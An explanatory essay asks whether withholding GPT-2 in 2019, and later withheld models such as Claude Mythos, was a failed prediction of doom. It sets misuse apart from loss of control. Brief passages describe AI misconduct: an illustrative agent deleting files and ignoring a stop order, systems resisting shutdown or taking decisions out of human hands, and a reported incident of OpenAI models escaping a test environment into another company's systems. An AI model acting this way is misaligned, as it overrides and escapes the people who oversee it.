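# Were GPT-2 and similar withheld AI models failed predictions of doom?

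## What OpenAI withheld in 2019 and what danger it named

GPT-2 is a language model, a computer program that writes text. OpenAI, an AI research laboratory, announced it on 14 February 2019. OpenAI published a small version that day but withheld the full model because it feared people would misuse it. It then released larger versions in stages, ending with the full model in November 2019. The widespread misuse it had feared did not follow.

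Withholding a model means not releasing it, or limiting who may use it, because of the harm it might do. Critics now cite the withholding of GPT-2 as an early false alarm by AI safety advocates, the people and organisations who argue that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and who press for precautions. Whether the example supports the criticism depends first on what OpenAI warned of in 2019.

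### The model and its weights

OpenAI trained GPT-2 only to predict the next word in a stretch of text. To produce a paragraph, the program predicts a word, adds it to the text and predicts again. Its training data was 40 gigabytes of text from about 8 million web pages that users of the forum Reddit had linked to and that at least a few other users had approved of. OpenAI's February 2019 announcement, *Better language models and their implications*, described GPT-2 as a scaled-up version of the laboratory's previous model, GPT, more than ten times as large and trained on more than ten times as much data. Although OpenAI had not trained it to translate or summarise, GPT-2 could do a little of both because ordinary web pages contain examples of people doing so.

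The results were impressive for 2019 but uneven. OpenAI estimated that about half the samples were reasonable on subjects the web covers heavily, such as Brexit. The model often did badly on technical subjects, and it sometimes described fires burning under water. The best-known sample continued an invented news item about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. In *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, an essay for The Gradient, Hugh Zhang (2019) noted that the unicorns seem to have one horn in the sample's first sentence and four in the second.

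The size of such a model is its number of parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts. The full GPT-2 has 1.5 billion. Most of them are weights, which set how strongly each small unit of the network affects the next. After training, these numbers hold everything the model has learned, so anyone with the file of weights and some fairly standard software can run the model. Releasing a model's weights means making that file available for download.

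*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes a range of release options from complete secrecy to full publication. In between, a developer can keep the weights and let outsiders send requests through a website or programming interface. It can then watch what people do with the model, turn some of them away, or switch it off. After publication it can do none of this. Anyone can copy the weights, retrain them or strip out their safeguards, and no one can recall the copies, so a developer can reverse a decision to withhold a model but not a decision to release it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a recent statement on what safety research should tackle first, likewise treats the spread of risk after release as irreversible.

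### The announcement of 14 February 2019

OpenAI held back the full model's weights, the dataset and the training code. It published a much smaller model, the code for generating text with it, and a technical paper. Its stated reason was concern that people would use large language models to generate "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale."

The announcement lists uses that OpenAI anticipated with approval, including writing assistants and better translation, and then four malicious ones. People might use the models to generate misleading news articles, impersonate others online, automate the production of abusive or faked social media posts, or automate the production of spam and phishing messages, the latter being fraudulent messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money.

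OpenAI also left room, in brackets, for "other applications we can't yet anticipate." This is the only phrase in the announcement that could be read as predicting a catastrophe. It belongs to a sentence about malicious purposes, so even the unforeseen applications would involve a person using the model to do harm. OpenAI then said that the public would need to become more sceptical of what it reads online, as it already had to be about deepfakes (video or audio that shows people saying or doing things they never said or did). It worried that synthetic text, images and sound might in combination give new capabilities to the trolls and political operators already at work on social media. OpenAI left the methods open, but its call for more sceptical readers suggests that it was worried about deception rather than the end of the world.

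In the announcement, OpenAI did not predict a catastrophe or describe any scenario of mass death or of a system escaping its developers. It wrote only that it could "imagine" the four harms and gave no probability for any of them, so strictly speaking it did not predict those either.

OpenAI's announcement also doesn't contain the phrase by which most people remember the episode, "too dangerous to release," which came from the press. The day after the announcement, Cockburn (2019), *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators*, reported in The Independent that the makers of GPT-2 considered it too dangerous to make public, and explained in the next sentence that they were worried about misuse. Zhang put the phrase in quotation marks when he described the flurry of coverage. The paraphrase has some basis, because OpenAI did judge that publishing the full model was, for the moment,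 a worse idea than keeping it. But it leaves out the kind of danger, so someone who meets the phrase alone years later, in an argument about human extinction, may well not realize that the worry was misuse.

OpenAI's announcement was also more tentative than the headline. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and wrote that it was not sure the decision was right. It hoped the case would help AI researchers develop publication norms, as researchers in biotechnology and cybersecurity had been trying to do for years, and it promised to discuss the matter publicly again in six months. However, it did connect the decision to its Charter, a statement of principles in which it had said it expected to publish less over time for safety and security reasons.

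OpenAI also admitted that some researchers had the technical means to reproduce GPT-2 and publish the result. Withholding the model could at best limit how many groups were able to do so at first and give people some months to discuss it. Those months would be useful to someone worried about a surge of fake reviews, but nearly worthless to someone who believed that publishing GPT-2 would bring disaster.

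People on both sides of the dispute seem to have understood the decision this way at the time. Zhang, who opposed withholding, divided risky technologies into destructive ones, such as chemical weapons and engineered viruses, and deceptive ones, such as Photoshop. He argued that access to the most dangerous destructive technologies has to be restricted, but that a deceptive technology loses most of its power once everybody knows about it. He counted GPT-2 as deceptive. Eric Zelikman's reply in the same magazine, *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* (2019), defended OpenAI. Zelikman mainly feared astroturfing, the use of masses of invented comments to fake grassroots support for a cause. But he too thought that GPT-2 "probably won't break the internet," and added that "we're not talking about Skynet," the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films. Both essays appeared within the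 year and agree about the kind of danger in question, though two essays in one magazine are hardly a survey of opinion.

### Nine months of staged release

The February announcement had no timetable. In May OpenAI called its approach "staged release". It would publish smaller versions of the model first and larger ones later, and watch for harm in between. It also shared the larger versions privately with partners in AI and security research. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's full account of the process, explains that the gaps between releases were meant to allow time to weigh risks and benefits as the models grew.

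| Date in 2019 | Version published | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | small | 117 million (corrected: 124 million) |
| May | medium | 345 million (corrected: 355 million) |
| 20 August | large | 774 million |
| 5 November | full | 1.5 billion |

The models have two sets of parameter counts because OpenAI miscounted at first, according to a note in its *gpt-2* code repository. People still use both sets. The 774-million version likewise appears as 762 million in the earlier posts.

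OpenAI reasoned differently at each step. In May it judged that the medium model was riskier than the small one but much less risky than the full one, and that many other groups could already train something like it. By August the evidence was mixed. Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell University had shown readers news articles that GPT-2 had written and a person had selected, as a propagandist would. In one group, 72% found them credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. OpenAI wrote that results like these made it more cautious about releasing language models in general. But it had also spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip company Nvidia had trained a version more than five times as large. That same month, outsiders published their own replication and estimated its computing cost at about $50,000. Researchers remained split, according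 to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), with some seeing a smart precaution and others a publicity stunt.

When OpenAI published the full model in November, it reported its partners' findings. The Cornell researchers had asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of ten. The medium model scored 6.07, the large one 6.72 and the full one 6.91, and the small difference between the last two made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had tested whether extremists could use GPT-2. They fine-tuned it, or trained it further on chosen texts, to produce propaganda for white supremacy, jihadist Islamism, Marxism and anarchism. OpenAI's own detection program recognised about 95% of the full model's output, which OpenAI considered too low to rely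 on without other checks.

So the model could do at least some of what OpenAI had feared, but OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far." It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had seen no cases of anyone doing so.

That finding was not conclusive, and OpenAI itself said that it could not know of every threat. Until that day OpenAI had released only the three smaller versions to the public, so the nine months of monitoring did not test the full model in open circulation. A small amount of misuse could also have gone unseen. A spammer who used GPT-2 competently would have been hard to spot, because detectors were far from the 99.9% accuracy or better that OpenAI thought a working system would need. Widespread misuse would have been difficult to overlook, however, and there was none.

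### What causes a harm, and how large it is

Arguments about GPT-2 tend to confuse two questions, one of which is what causes the harm. Misuse is harm done by people who use an AI system for bad ends, such as fraud, propaganda or hacking. Loss of control is harm from an AI system's own conduct when its developers cannot direct or stop it. Specialists routinely treat misuse and loss of control separately. Bengio and colleagues discuss malicious use in one part of their chapter on risks and loss of control in another, under malfunctions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* has separate headings for the misuse of published models and for loss of control.

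The other question is how large the harm is. A limited harm is one that society can absorb, however bad it is for the victims. A catastrophic harm kills people on a mass scale or does comparable damage. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of permanent and drastic damage to humanity's future. The borders between these categories are fuzzy, but what follows doesn't depend on drawing them exactly.

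Since either cause can in principle go with any size, the two questions make a grid. The entries are illustrations, not forecasts.

| | Limited | Catastrophic | Existential |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Misuse** | Fraudsters automate phishing; propagandists automate fake comments | A terrorist group uses AI advice to make and spread a deadly pathogen | Attackers release engineered diseases that humanity does not survive |
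| **Loss of control** | An AI agent deletes a company's files and ignores the order to stop | A system that runs a power grid resists shutdown and people die in large numbers | AI systems take decisions out of human hands for good |

GPT-2 belongs in the top left cell. There is little doubt about the cause, because each of the four harms on OpenAI's list requires a person with a bad purpose. The model was also a poor candidate for anything in the lower row, because all it did was continue a passage of text. Bengio and colleagues list abilities that a system would probably need before it could escape control, including acting on long plans, evading monitoring and copying itself.

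GPT-2's place in the column for limited harm is an inference from the kinds of harm OpenAI named, since OpenAI never said how much damage it expected. Later experience supports the inference, because societies have so far absorbed these harms. Far better systems than GPT-2 now produce fakes that people fail to recognise. Bengio and colleagues cite one experiment in which participants, after a five-minute conversation, mistook text from OpenAI's later model GPT-4o for a human's 77% of the time, and another in which listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speaker in 80% of cases. Criminals use such material for fraud and blackmail, and reported incidents have risen steeply since 2021. Yet Bengio and colleagues found little systematic evidence that manipulation by AI is widespread or especially effective outside the laboratory, and only around 1% of the posts that social media users see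 flagged as misleading count as AI-generated. OpenAI's list looks like a decent guide to what people would try once the tools were good enough. Either GPT-2 was not yet good enough, or few people bothered to use it for these purposes.

Misuse of AI, and not only runaway machines, could threaten large numbers of people. Defenders of AI safety advocates can overlook this as easily as their critics. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because, as Bengio and colleagues report, they could not exclude the possibility that the models would help novices build biological or chemical weapons. A person who used a model to start a pandemic would be misusing it in the same sense as a spammer who misuses GPT-2, and might kill millions. OpenAI's warning was modest because of the particular misuses it listed, so it is not enough to answer the critics by pointing out that OpenAI warned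 "only" of misuse.

### Crying wolf and shifting goalposts

Critics make two similar-sounding complaints about AI safety advocates, and each needs different evidence. One is the crying-wolf charge, that advocates have raised false alarms and so deserve less belief now. For example, a commentator might write that experts panicked over GPT-2, nothing happened, and their fears about today's models can therefore be dismissed.

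The goalpost-shifting charge is that advocates name a condition for alarm, see it met without disaster, and then name a new one. For example, an advocate might say that we should worry once a machine can pass for a human in conversation. When chatbots reach that point without disaster, the advocate says that the real threshold is a machine that can do scientific research by itself.

To prove that someone cried wolf, a critic has to show that they warned of a harm that failed to arrive. Proving that someone shifted the goalposts requires a threshold, evidence that AI crossed it, and a new threshold from the same people, or at least from people who can fairly answer for one another. This second charge doesn't require a failed prediction, so an advocate might be guilty of either without the other. For example, someone who predicted a wave of machine-written spam for 2019 but never mentioned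 a threshold was wrong about the spam but didn't shift the goalposts.

GPT-2 fits the charge of crying wolf more readily than the charge of shifting goalposts. OpenAI gave a warning and the aftermath was uneventful, although the warning was about fake news, impersonation, abuse and spam. GPT-2 would count as a shifted goalpost only if someone had said beforehand that a model of about its ability would bring disaster, and OpenAI's announcement did not say that.

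## The critics' case: the same people keep raising the same alarm

In April 2026 Anthropic, an AI company founded by former OpenAI staff, withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because it considered the model dangerously good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Two months later it began selling a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards. Critics saw this as a repeat of what happened with GPT-2 in 2019.

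Their complaints differ, though. The literal complaint is that OpenAI said GPT-2 would be catastrophic, and it wasn't. The track-record complaint is that the same people keep warning of harms that mostly don't occur. The marketing complaint is that companies talk about danger because it helps them sell their products, and the credibility complaint is that each false alarm makes a true one harder to believe. Only the literal complaint depends on GPT-2 having been a prediction of doom, so quoting OpenAI's announcement is not enough to answer the other three.

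### Gary Marcus's post of June 2026

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus combined several of these complaints in a short post, *The revenge of Claude Mythos*. He began with the alarm of two months earlier, citing a post on X by the news outlet Axios, a frightened column by Thomas Friedman in The New York Times, and Anthropic's "hushed meetings in Washington." He wrote that Anthropic's valuation had leapt afterwards, yet "the world has not ended". He added that Anthropic had "tacked some guardrails on" a model once considered too dangerous to release and was now selling it to anyone who could pay.

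Marcus also found Anthropic's conduct hard to reconcile with its statements. The company had once said it would not work on the most advanced models because they were dangerous, but it was now competing with its rivals on every benchmark. It had also called for an option to pause development, which Marcus thinks it would never use on its own.

He then pointed out that Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, all now at Anthropic, co-wrote OpenAI's 2019 announcement of GPT-2. He said they had been "running literally the same play" for seven years. By his account, they scare people, the scare brings media interest and hype, they eventually release the model, and then they repeat the process.

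The day after Anthropic announced Mythos, Marcus listed his doubts in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*. He wrote that the testers had turned off sandboxing, a protection that isolates a program from the rest of the computer, which made the model's job easier than it would be in real life. He added that models anyone can download could already do a fair amount of the same work in a simplified set-up, and that Mythos was only incrementally better than its recent predecessors. "To a certain degree," he wrote, "I feel that we were played." But unlike people who want no rules for AI, he also took the demonstration as proof that "we need to get our regulatory and technical house in order."

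Marcus's first reaction, in *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, was even darker. He wrote that he could not tell how much trouble Mythos had put everyone in, but that time to prepare was running out. He thought Anthropic's plan to work with other companies on security was probably good, as long as it was accompanied by law enforcement and regulation.

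Marcus also thinks the harms OpenAI named in 2019 are real. In another 2026 essay, *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he complained that people neglect cybercrime, misinformation and fake pornography of real people because "unrealistic melodrama sucks away attention." Misleading news articles came first on OpenAI's list of worries about GPT-2, so he seems to object to how these people announce their worries and what they do next, rather than to the worry about machine-written propaganda itself.

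### The literal version

Hardly anyone states the literal version of the claim in full under their own name, though Marcus comes close. A few lines after observing that the world has not ended, he refers to "the original 2019 GPT-2 is too dangerous to release blog post", as though that were its title. His remark about the world concerns Mythos, but a reader who has never seen the 2019 announcement could easily connect the two and conclude that OpenAI had forecast the end of the world then as well.

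Something similar happened on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. On 8 April 2026, a user called surprisetalk (2026) posted a link to Slate's 2019 article about GPT-2, and a commenter asked for a compilation of "all these classic OpenAI moments", including "GPT-2 too dangerous". On 9 June, users were discussing the story again under the title "GPT-2: Too Dangerous To Release (2019)". That link leads to a blog post from December 2022, although the date in the title makes it look like a document from 2019.

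A forum commenter introduced Mythos as the work of "the same guy" who had called GPT-2 too dangerous to release, evidently meaning Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. OpenAI's 2019 announcement doesn't support this. Seven people signed it: Alec Radford, Jeffrey Wu, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Jack Clark, Miles Brundage and Ilya Sutskever. They wrote as "we" throughout, and the words "too dangerous" came from the press. When OpenAI explained staged release in May 2019, Clark was again an author but neither Amodei was.

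If any one person spoke for the decision, it was probably Clark, OpenAI's policy director at the time. The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator* attributed to Clark the statement of concern that OpenAI emailed to selected journalists before the announcement, and blamed the headlines for presenting a fairly ordinary improvement in text generation as an AI too dangerous to release. Dario Amodei did not write the sentence that people now quote as his, but he shares responsibility for the 2019 warning with six co-authors, and it is fair to hold that against him if the warning was a bad one.

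OpenAI's statements therefore refute the literal version, regardless of what happened afterwards. Most of the named critics could make a better argument.

### The track-record version

A critic can concede that the GPT-2 warning was only ever about spam and propaganda, and that the Mythos warning was about hacking, and still object that the same people overstated the danger both times. This kind of objection is reasonable because it holds particular people to particular statements. Marcus is right about the names, since three of the seven 2019 authors went on to found Anthropic.

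It is hard to compile a long list of alarms that all involve the same people. Marcus speaks of seven years, but his post has two episodes, one at each end. The Hacker News commenter who wanted a compilation had more, citing claims that the image generator DALL-E was too scary and that an internal project called Q*, or Strawberry, had OpenAI's own researchers panicking. All of these date from 2021 or later, when the Amodeis and Clark had already left OpenAI. They may embarrass OpenAI, but they cannot show that Anthropic's founders have a habit of raising the alarm.

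The pattern of warning, delay and eventual release is also ambiguous, because it fits both a company that exaggerated a danger for attention and one that sincerely wanted a few months to look for problems. To tell them apart, we would need to know whether the warning was reasonable when the company gave it and whether the company used the delay for anything, and the eventual release doesn't show either. OpenAI did at least volunteer, in *GPT-2 1.5B release*, that it had found no strong evidence of misuse.

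Not every critic of Mythos considers GPT-2 a false alarm, either. In June, the Hacker News user minimaxir argued that caution was fairer in 2019, when nobody knew what reliable text generation would do to society. Minimaxir thought people understood the social effects better by 2026, and called Anthropic's declaration of danger "a marketing gimmick."

Willison (2024) reports in *GPT-2 five years later* that Clark, looking back on the decision, applied a lesson from financial trading to AI: you can be right about what will happen and still have little chance of getting the timing right. By then, Willison noted, anyone could train a model of GPT-2's class from scratch for about $20. Critics can fairly point out that a warning that comes years too early still burdens the people who act on it, even if the harm eventually occurs.

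Some critics point to similar past alarms, regardless of who raised them. Jimmy Wales, the founder of Wikipedia, answered the Mythos announcement with quotations from 1995 about the upcoming release of SATAN, a program for finding security holes in computer networks. One person had compared it to "handing a gun to a 12-year-old". Wales said SATAN did none of the terrible things people expected. Mathew Ingram, the journalist who reported the exchange in *Anthropic's new Mythos model*, thought the point fair but doubted that an administrator's tool from 1995 was much of a guide to a modern AI system.

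Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, make a more careful version of this argument. In Princeton Engineering's *Is AI too dangerous to release openly?* (2024), they wrote that they had "noticed a pattern" in which far-out risks such as bioterrorism, attacks on nuclear infrastructure or human extinction make headlines, frighten people and skew policy. They do not mention GPT-2. They ask whether a published model helps a bad actor more than existing alternatives do, and they thought that language models mostly had not. Researchers at MIT had warned that open models could increase biological risks, but the information they obtained was also on Wikipedia. In a simulation by the research organisation RAND, people with access to open models did no better at developing bioweapons than people with only the internet.

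That finding covered models from 2023 and early 2024. A year later, several developers could no longer rule out that their new models would help a novice build such a weapon, so it is weak evidence about later models. A fair record of warnings about releasing models should also include the ones that came true, and Narayanan and Kapoor were more even-handed about past warnings than the phrase "a pattern" might suggest. They pointed out that people had widely used offshoots of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, to make sexual images of real people without consent, and that no developer could fix this once the model was public.

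### The marketing version

In Ingram's retelling of the boy who cried wolf, the boy has spent $300 billion on an animatronic wolf, is selling shares in "Wolf Inc.", and wants the town to put him in charge of wolf control. Ingram also repeated Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine's name for the technique, "business negging", after the practice of insulting someone to attract them. The retelling covers two motives. A company might talk up danger to impress customers and investors, since a model that can do terrible things must be powerful, or to get rules that suit it.

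David Sacks has made the argument about rules most forcefully. In October 2025, when he was the White House's chief adviser on AI, he replied to an essay in which Clark admitted some fear of the systems his company was building. Sacks wrote that Anthropic was running a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Regulatory capture means bending public rules to serve the companies they apply to. Sacks claims that Anthropic frightens governments into passing strict rules that Anthropic can easily meet but smaller rivals cannot.

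Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026, after he had left the White House, and Amodei defended Anthropic in a post on X. Kahn (2026) describes the exchange in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*. Amodei said that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down the leading companies and help smaller competitors, and that many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training. Sacks replied that any AI regulator would be a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that license drivers, and that models would wait for approval while China raced ahead. Such exemptions do count against the simplest form of the charge, since a rule meant to crush small companies would be unlikely to exempt them, but they don't answer Sacks's worry about delay.

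Sacks did not mention GPT-2 in either exchange, and it would have been a poor example for him because neither policy OpenAI raised in 2019 would have kept a competitor out of the market. OpenAI asked governments to consider monitoring the spread and social effects of AI, and added in a footnote that politicians might want penalties for people who misused such systems.

The episode better supports the charge that OpenAI wanted attention. OpenAI briefed journalists in advance, under an agreement not to publish before a set time, although The Next Web considered that normal practice. In its account of the release, OpenAI said the technology might help trolls and spammers, then ended with a recruitment notice for anyone excited about working on it. However, OpenAI gave away every version of GPT-2 rather than selling it.

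The sums are much larger for Mythos, but the commercial evidence is no easier to interpret. Marcus is right that Anthropic's valuation rose after the announcement, reaching $965 billion in a funding round in May. But the company's revenue was also growing quickly. According to Bloomberg figures cited by Kahn, its annual pace was $47 billion in May and $65 billion in August, more than seven times the pace at the end of 2025. Bloomberg credited this partly to demand for Anthropic's coding tools. Investors therefore had a strong reason to pay more whether or not anyone had frightened them. The scare may also have raised the valuation, but we can't tell by how much from the rise alone.

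Warnings can also cost a company money. In June the US government temporarily restricted foreign access to Fable 5, which Anthropic had just released to the public, and the company took the model offline for everyone. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who mocked Anthropic in *The Anthropic Fable Farce* for "a model too dangerous to release — until it wasn't", was among the customers who logged in and found it gone. The investor Gavin Baker, whose remarks on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts set off the August argument, complained that Amodei's warnings had turned the public against AI and were making business difficult for the whole industry. Perhaps the warnings are good for Anthropic and bad for everyone else, but a critic who says that fear sells AI and also that fear is ruining the market for it needs to explain how both can be true.

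The marketing version is still popular. In October, Higgins (2026) applied it in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* to a July incident in which OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Higgins thought people panicked because they uncritically accepted the industry's own stories about how powerful its agents are. However, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the incident, which would be an expensive way to get publicity.

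Unlike Sacks and Marcus, who allege tactics, Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, accuses Anthropic of bad judgement. Telecom Live's *Meta's most-popular former employee and father of AI Yann LeCun* quotes him dismissing Mythos as "BS from self-delusion." He was responding to a claim by Aisle, an AI security company, that smaller and cheaper models could do much of the same analysis. If he is right, the people at Anthropic believe their own warnings but are mistaken.

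Whether a warning is true doesn't depend on the motive or sincerity of the person giving it. Locksmiths profit from warning people about burglars, but burglars are real. Ingram took a similar view of Mythos, concluding that Anthropic oversells its models but that this one might be as dangerous as the company claimed. The argument that such warnings are marketing gives people a good reason to want independent evidence, but it becomes useless when they treat every warning as proof of salesmanship. After the Hacker News user minimaxir called the Mythos warning a gimmick, another user asked what a laboratory could publish that people would accept as genuine. One person replied that it was almost impossible.

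### The credibility version

Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, said while moderating a panel at the newspaper's DealBook Summit in December 2024 that there was a "crying wolf problem among AI safety advocates." He said people were starting to discount their predictions because AI systems "keep being released and keep not ending the world."

Roose named no failed prediction, and he didn't need one because he was describing an audience. If enough people believe that OpenAI once forecast disaster from GPT-2, they will discount the next warning as heavily as if it had. The credibility version of the critics' case therefore holds even after the GPT-2 story is corrected, and the false memory makes the problem worse. It also makes blame harder to assign, since headline writers and critics who repeat the headline may be responsible for some of the lost trust.

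The idea that repeated warnings have made people tune out fits badly with public hostility to AI. In August 2026, Baker complained that the public had become overwhelmingly negative about AI, to the point of fighting the construction of data centres. That hostility may have little to do with fear of catastrophe, since Kahn reports that Amodei put it down to a lack of trust in AI companies.

Marcus shares Roose's concern. He expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can match people across most intellectual work, and fears "a boy-who-cried wolf situation when true AGI does arrive". He approvingly quotes the writer Casey Mock, who holds that the forecasts of "the doomer community" have been wrong "nearly without exception". He also thinks that advocates, by insisting that language models would soon change everything, gave the companies free publicity and persuaded governments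 that they had to have the technology. His example is Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, who turned to OpenAI for a more compliant deal when Amodei resisted military uses such as mass surveillance. Marcus thinks the hype may partly explain why Hegseth was so aggressive.

Marcus is most annoyed by forecasts that AGI is two to three years away. He was already calling them absurd in a draft from the summer of 2025, so the shortest of them does not run out until the summer of 2027. They may turn out to be wrong, but it is too early to count them as false alarms.

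Some of the people whose credibility is at stake share this fear. *Conversation among Cade Metz, Michael Vassar, Jessica Taylor* appeared on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety advocates write. In it, one contributor said that if today's language models prove not to be the superintelligence that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has warned about, the movement could "justifiably" lose a lot of credibility for crying wolf, even though the real danger might still be five, ten or fifteen years off. Another contributor wished that somebody prominent would say both that such a system is a long way off and that building it would kill everyone, so that at least one person would still be believable afterwards. The same contributor then doubted whether credibility works that way, since it doesn't seem to in many other fields.

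## The reply: a warning about spam was not a warning about extinction

People who defend AI safety advocates usually reply that OpenAI was worried about GPT-2 being used for fake news and spam, not about the end of the world. That is accurate, but it combines several separate questions, and a critic who is wrong about one may be right about another. To use GPT-2 as a failed prediction of doom, a critic has to be right about what kind of harm OpenAI warned of, how large and how likely OpenAI thought it was, which system the warning was about, and whether OpenAI was making a prediction at all.

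### What a critic would have to show

Every harm OpenAI listed for GPT-2 requires a person who wants to cause it. OpenAI never said it feared that the model would do something its developers could not stop, which is what the critic would need to show. Talk of extinction still entered the discussion early. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, responded to the announcement by calling for education about AI, "not existential fear-mongering about vague threats." The EFF had just complained about misinformation and media hype, so it may have had the press in mind as much as OpenAI.

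Misuse can be catastrophic too, but the critic would have to show that OpenAI expected damage on that scale. The closest the announcement comes is OpenAI's statement that its results, together with earlier work on images, audio and video, implied that technology was "reducing the cost of generating fake content and waging disinformation campaigns." OpenAI stated this flatly, whereas it had only said it could "imagine" the four malicious uses. Cheap propaganda can damage an election, and a critic could reasonably argue that OpenAI was hinting at harm to politics in general. Even on that reading, the worst outcome is a badly misinformed public.

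When nothing bad happens, that counts heavily against someone who was nearly sure of trouble, but hardly at all against someone who thought it unlikely. In *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, the blogger Scott Alexander gives the example of two theories about Vladimir Putin that seem equally plausible. In the first, each new type of weapon the United States gives Ukraine carries a 2% chance that he will use a tactical nuclear weapon, and in the second there is no such chance. After three new weapons and no nuclear strike, the probability of the first theory has fallen only from 50% to 48.5%. If that theory had put the chance at 90% each time, its probability would have fallen to about 0.1%.

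So the critic would have to show that OpenAI thought the harms were likely, and OpenAI gave no probability. This makes the warning hard to refute, but OpenAI deserves little credit for that. EFF objected that OpenAI had published only a bulleted list of general risks without any rigorous assessment, which made it hard for independent researchers to study those risks. If OpenAI had, for example, put the chance of a large GPT-2 spam campaign that year at 10%, we could now count that forecast for or against it.

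The critic also needs the warning to have been about GPT-2 rather than its successors, and the evidence for that is mixed. When OpenAI explained its decision, it cited concerns about "large language models" in general. It expected those concerns to grow over time, and said so again in August 2019. Events in 2019 could not refute a warning about later systems. But OpenAI withheld GPT-2 itself, so it must have thought there was at least some chance that this model would cause trouble.

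Pointing to future systems is also an easy defense, because anyone whose warning fails can say they meant the next model. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a reply to critics of their AI company Mechanize, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that AI safety advocates have no standard argument to respond to and no single text that unites them. A defender of OpenAI can avoid this objection by citing the company's 2019 statements of concern about later models and admitting that the company was also concerned about GPT-2.

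Even a warning about GPT-2 itself need not be a prediction. Alexander imagines a doctor whose patient wants to try an experimental drug. The doctor advises against taking 100 milligrams because nobody knows whether it is safe. The patient takes it and is fine. The same thing happens at 250 and 500 milligrams, and the patient decides the doctor is a fraud. Then the patient takes 1,000 milligrams and dies. The doctor's advice against taking 100 milligrams was never a prediction that it would kill anyone.

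OpenAI released GPT-2 in larger and larger versions. When it published the 774-million-parameter version, it planned to release the full model within a few months, but said that misuse or its partners' findings could change the plan. OpenAI would have had no reason to wait for such evidence if it had been certain that the full model would cause harm.

This precaution would count as a failed prediction only if OpenAI had written that GPT-2 *would* do harm. The critic could more easily argue that the precaution was a mistake, by showing that the delay was likely to do more harm than good, given what people knew in February 2019. Some researchers thought so at the time, including a team that had built a similar model.

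### Why developers held back three other models

In mid-2019 researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI presented Grover, a program that writes fake news articles to order, including the headline, date and authors. Its largest version was the same size as the full GPT-2. In *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) asked people to rate the trustworthiness of articles on a scale up to 3. Human-written propaganda averaged 2.19, and Grover's rewrites of it averaged 2.42. But Grover was also the best detector of its own articles, distinguishing them from human ones with 92% accuracy, compared with 73% for the next best detector. Zellers and colleagues concluded that if developers kept such generators private, there would be little defence against people who built their own.

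Even so, they at first published only the smaller versions and shared the largest with more than 30 research teams that had applied for it, as Rowan Zellers, then a doctoral student, explained in The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover*. He thought the danger was limited for the time being, because neither Grover nor GPT-2 could write news of human quality and a propagandist would need a lot of human labour to direct them. He was more worried about bigger models that a well-funded adversary could train, since Grover had cost only $35,000. He also complained that OpenAI had let journalists try the full GPT-2 while researchers working on defences initially got a weaker one. In September 2019 the Grover team dropped the application form and let anyone download the largest version.

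In March 2024, OpenAI held back another system, Voice Engine, which can imitate a person's voice from a 15-second recording. OpenAI was already using it for the preset voices in ChatGPT, but let only a small group of partners copy a voice of their choice. In *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024), OpenAI attributed its caution to "the potential for synthetic voice misuse" and noted that the risks were especially worrying in an election year. It banned its partners from impersonating anyone without consent, and urged banks to stop using customers' voices to confirm their identity. In June, it wrote in *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) that the system was still not widely available.

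This worry was realistic. Fortune (2024) reported that when OpenAI made its announcement, the authorities in New Hampshire were already investigating automated calls to thousands of voters in a fake version of President Joe Biden's voice. Several start-ups were also selling voice-cloning technology, so withholding Voice Engine could at most keep one more tool from the public.

Microsoft was less explicit about VALL-E 2, another program that imitates voices. Microsoft's *VALL-E Family* calls it "purely a research project" and says there are no plans to turn it into a product or widen public access. The page mentions that people might misuse the program to fool voice identification or impersonate a particular speaker, but it does not give this as the reason for keeping the program private. Yet the headline of Live Science's *AI speech generator 'reaches human parity'* said scientists considered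 VALL-E 2 "too dangerous to release", a phrase that does not appear on Microsoft's page. Journalists had used the same phrase about GPT-2 five years earlier.

| Model | Who could use it at first | What the developer wrote about the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Grover (2019) | Anyone, for the smaller versions; research teams that applied, for the largest | Adversaries might generate fake news and targeted propaganda |
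| Voice Engine (2024) | A small group of partners, for copying voices | People might misuse synthetic voices, for example to impersonate others; the risks were a particular concern in an election year |
| VALL-E 2 (2024) | No public access | People might fool voice identification or impersonate a speaker; Microsoft does not give this as its reason for withholding |

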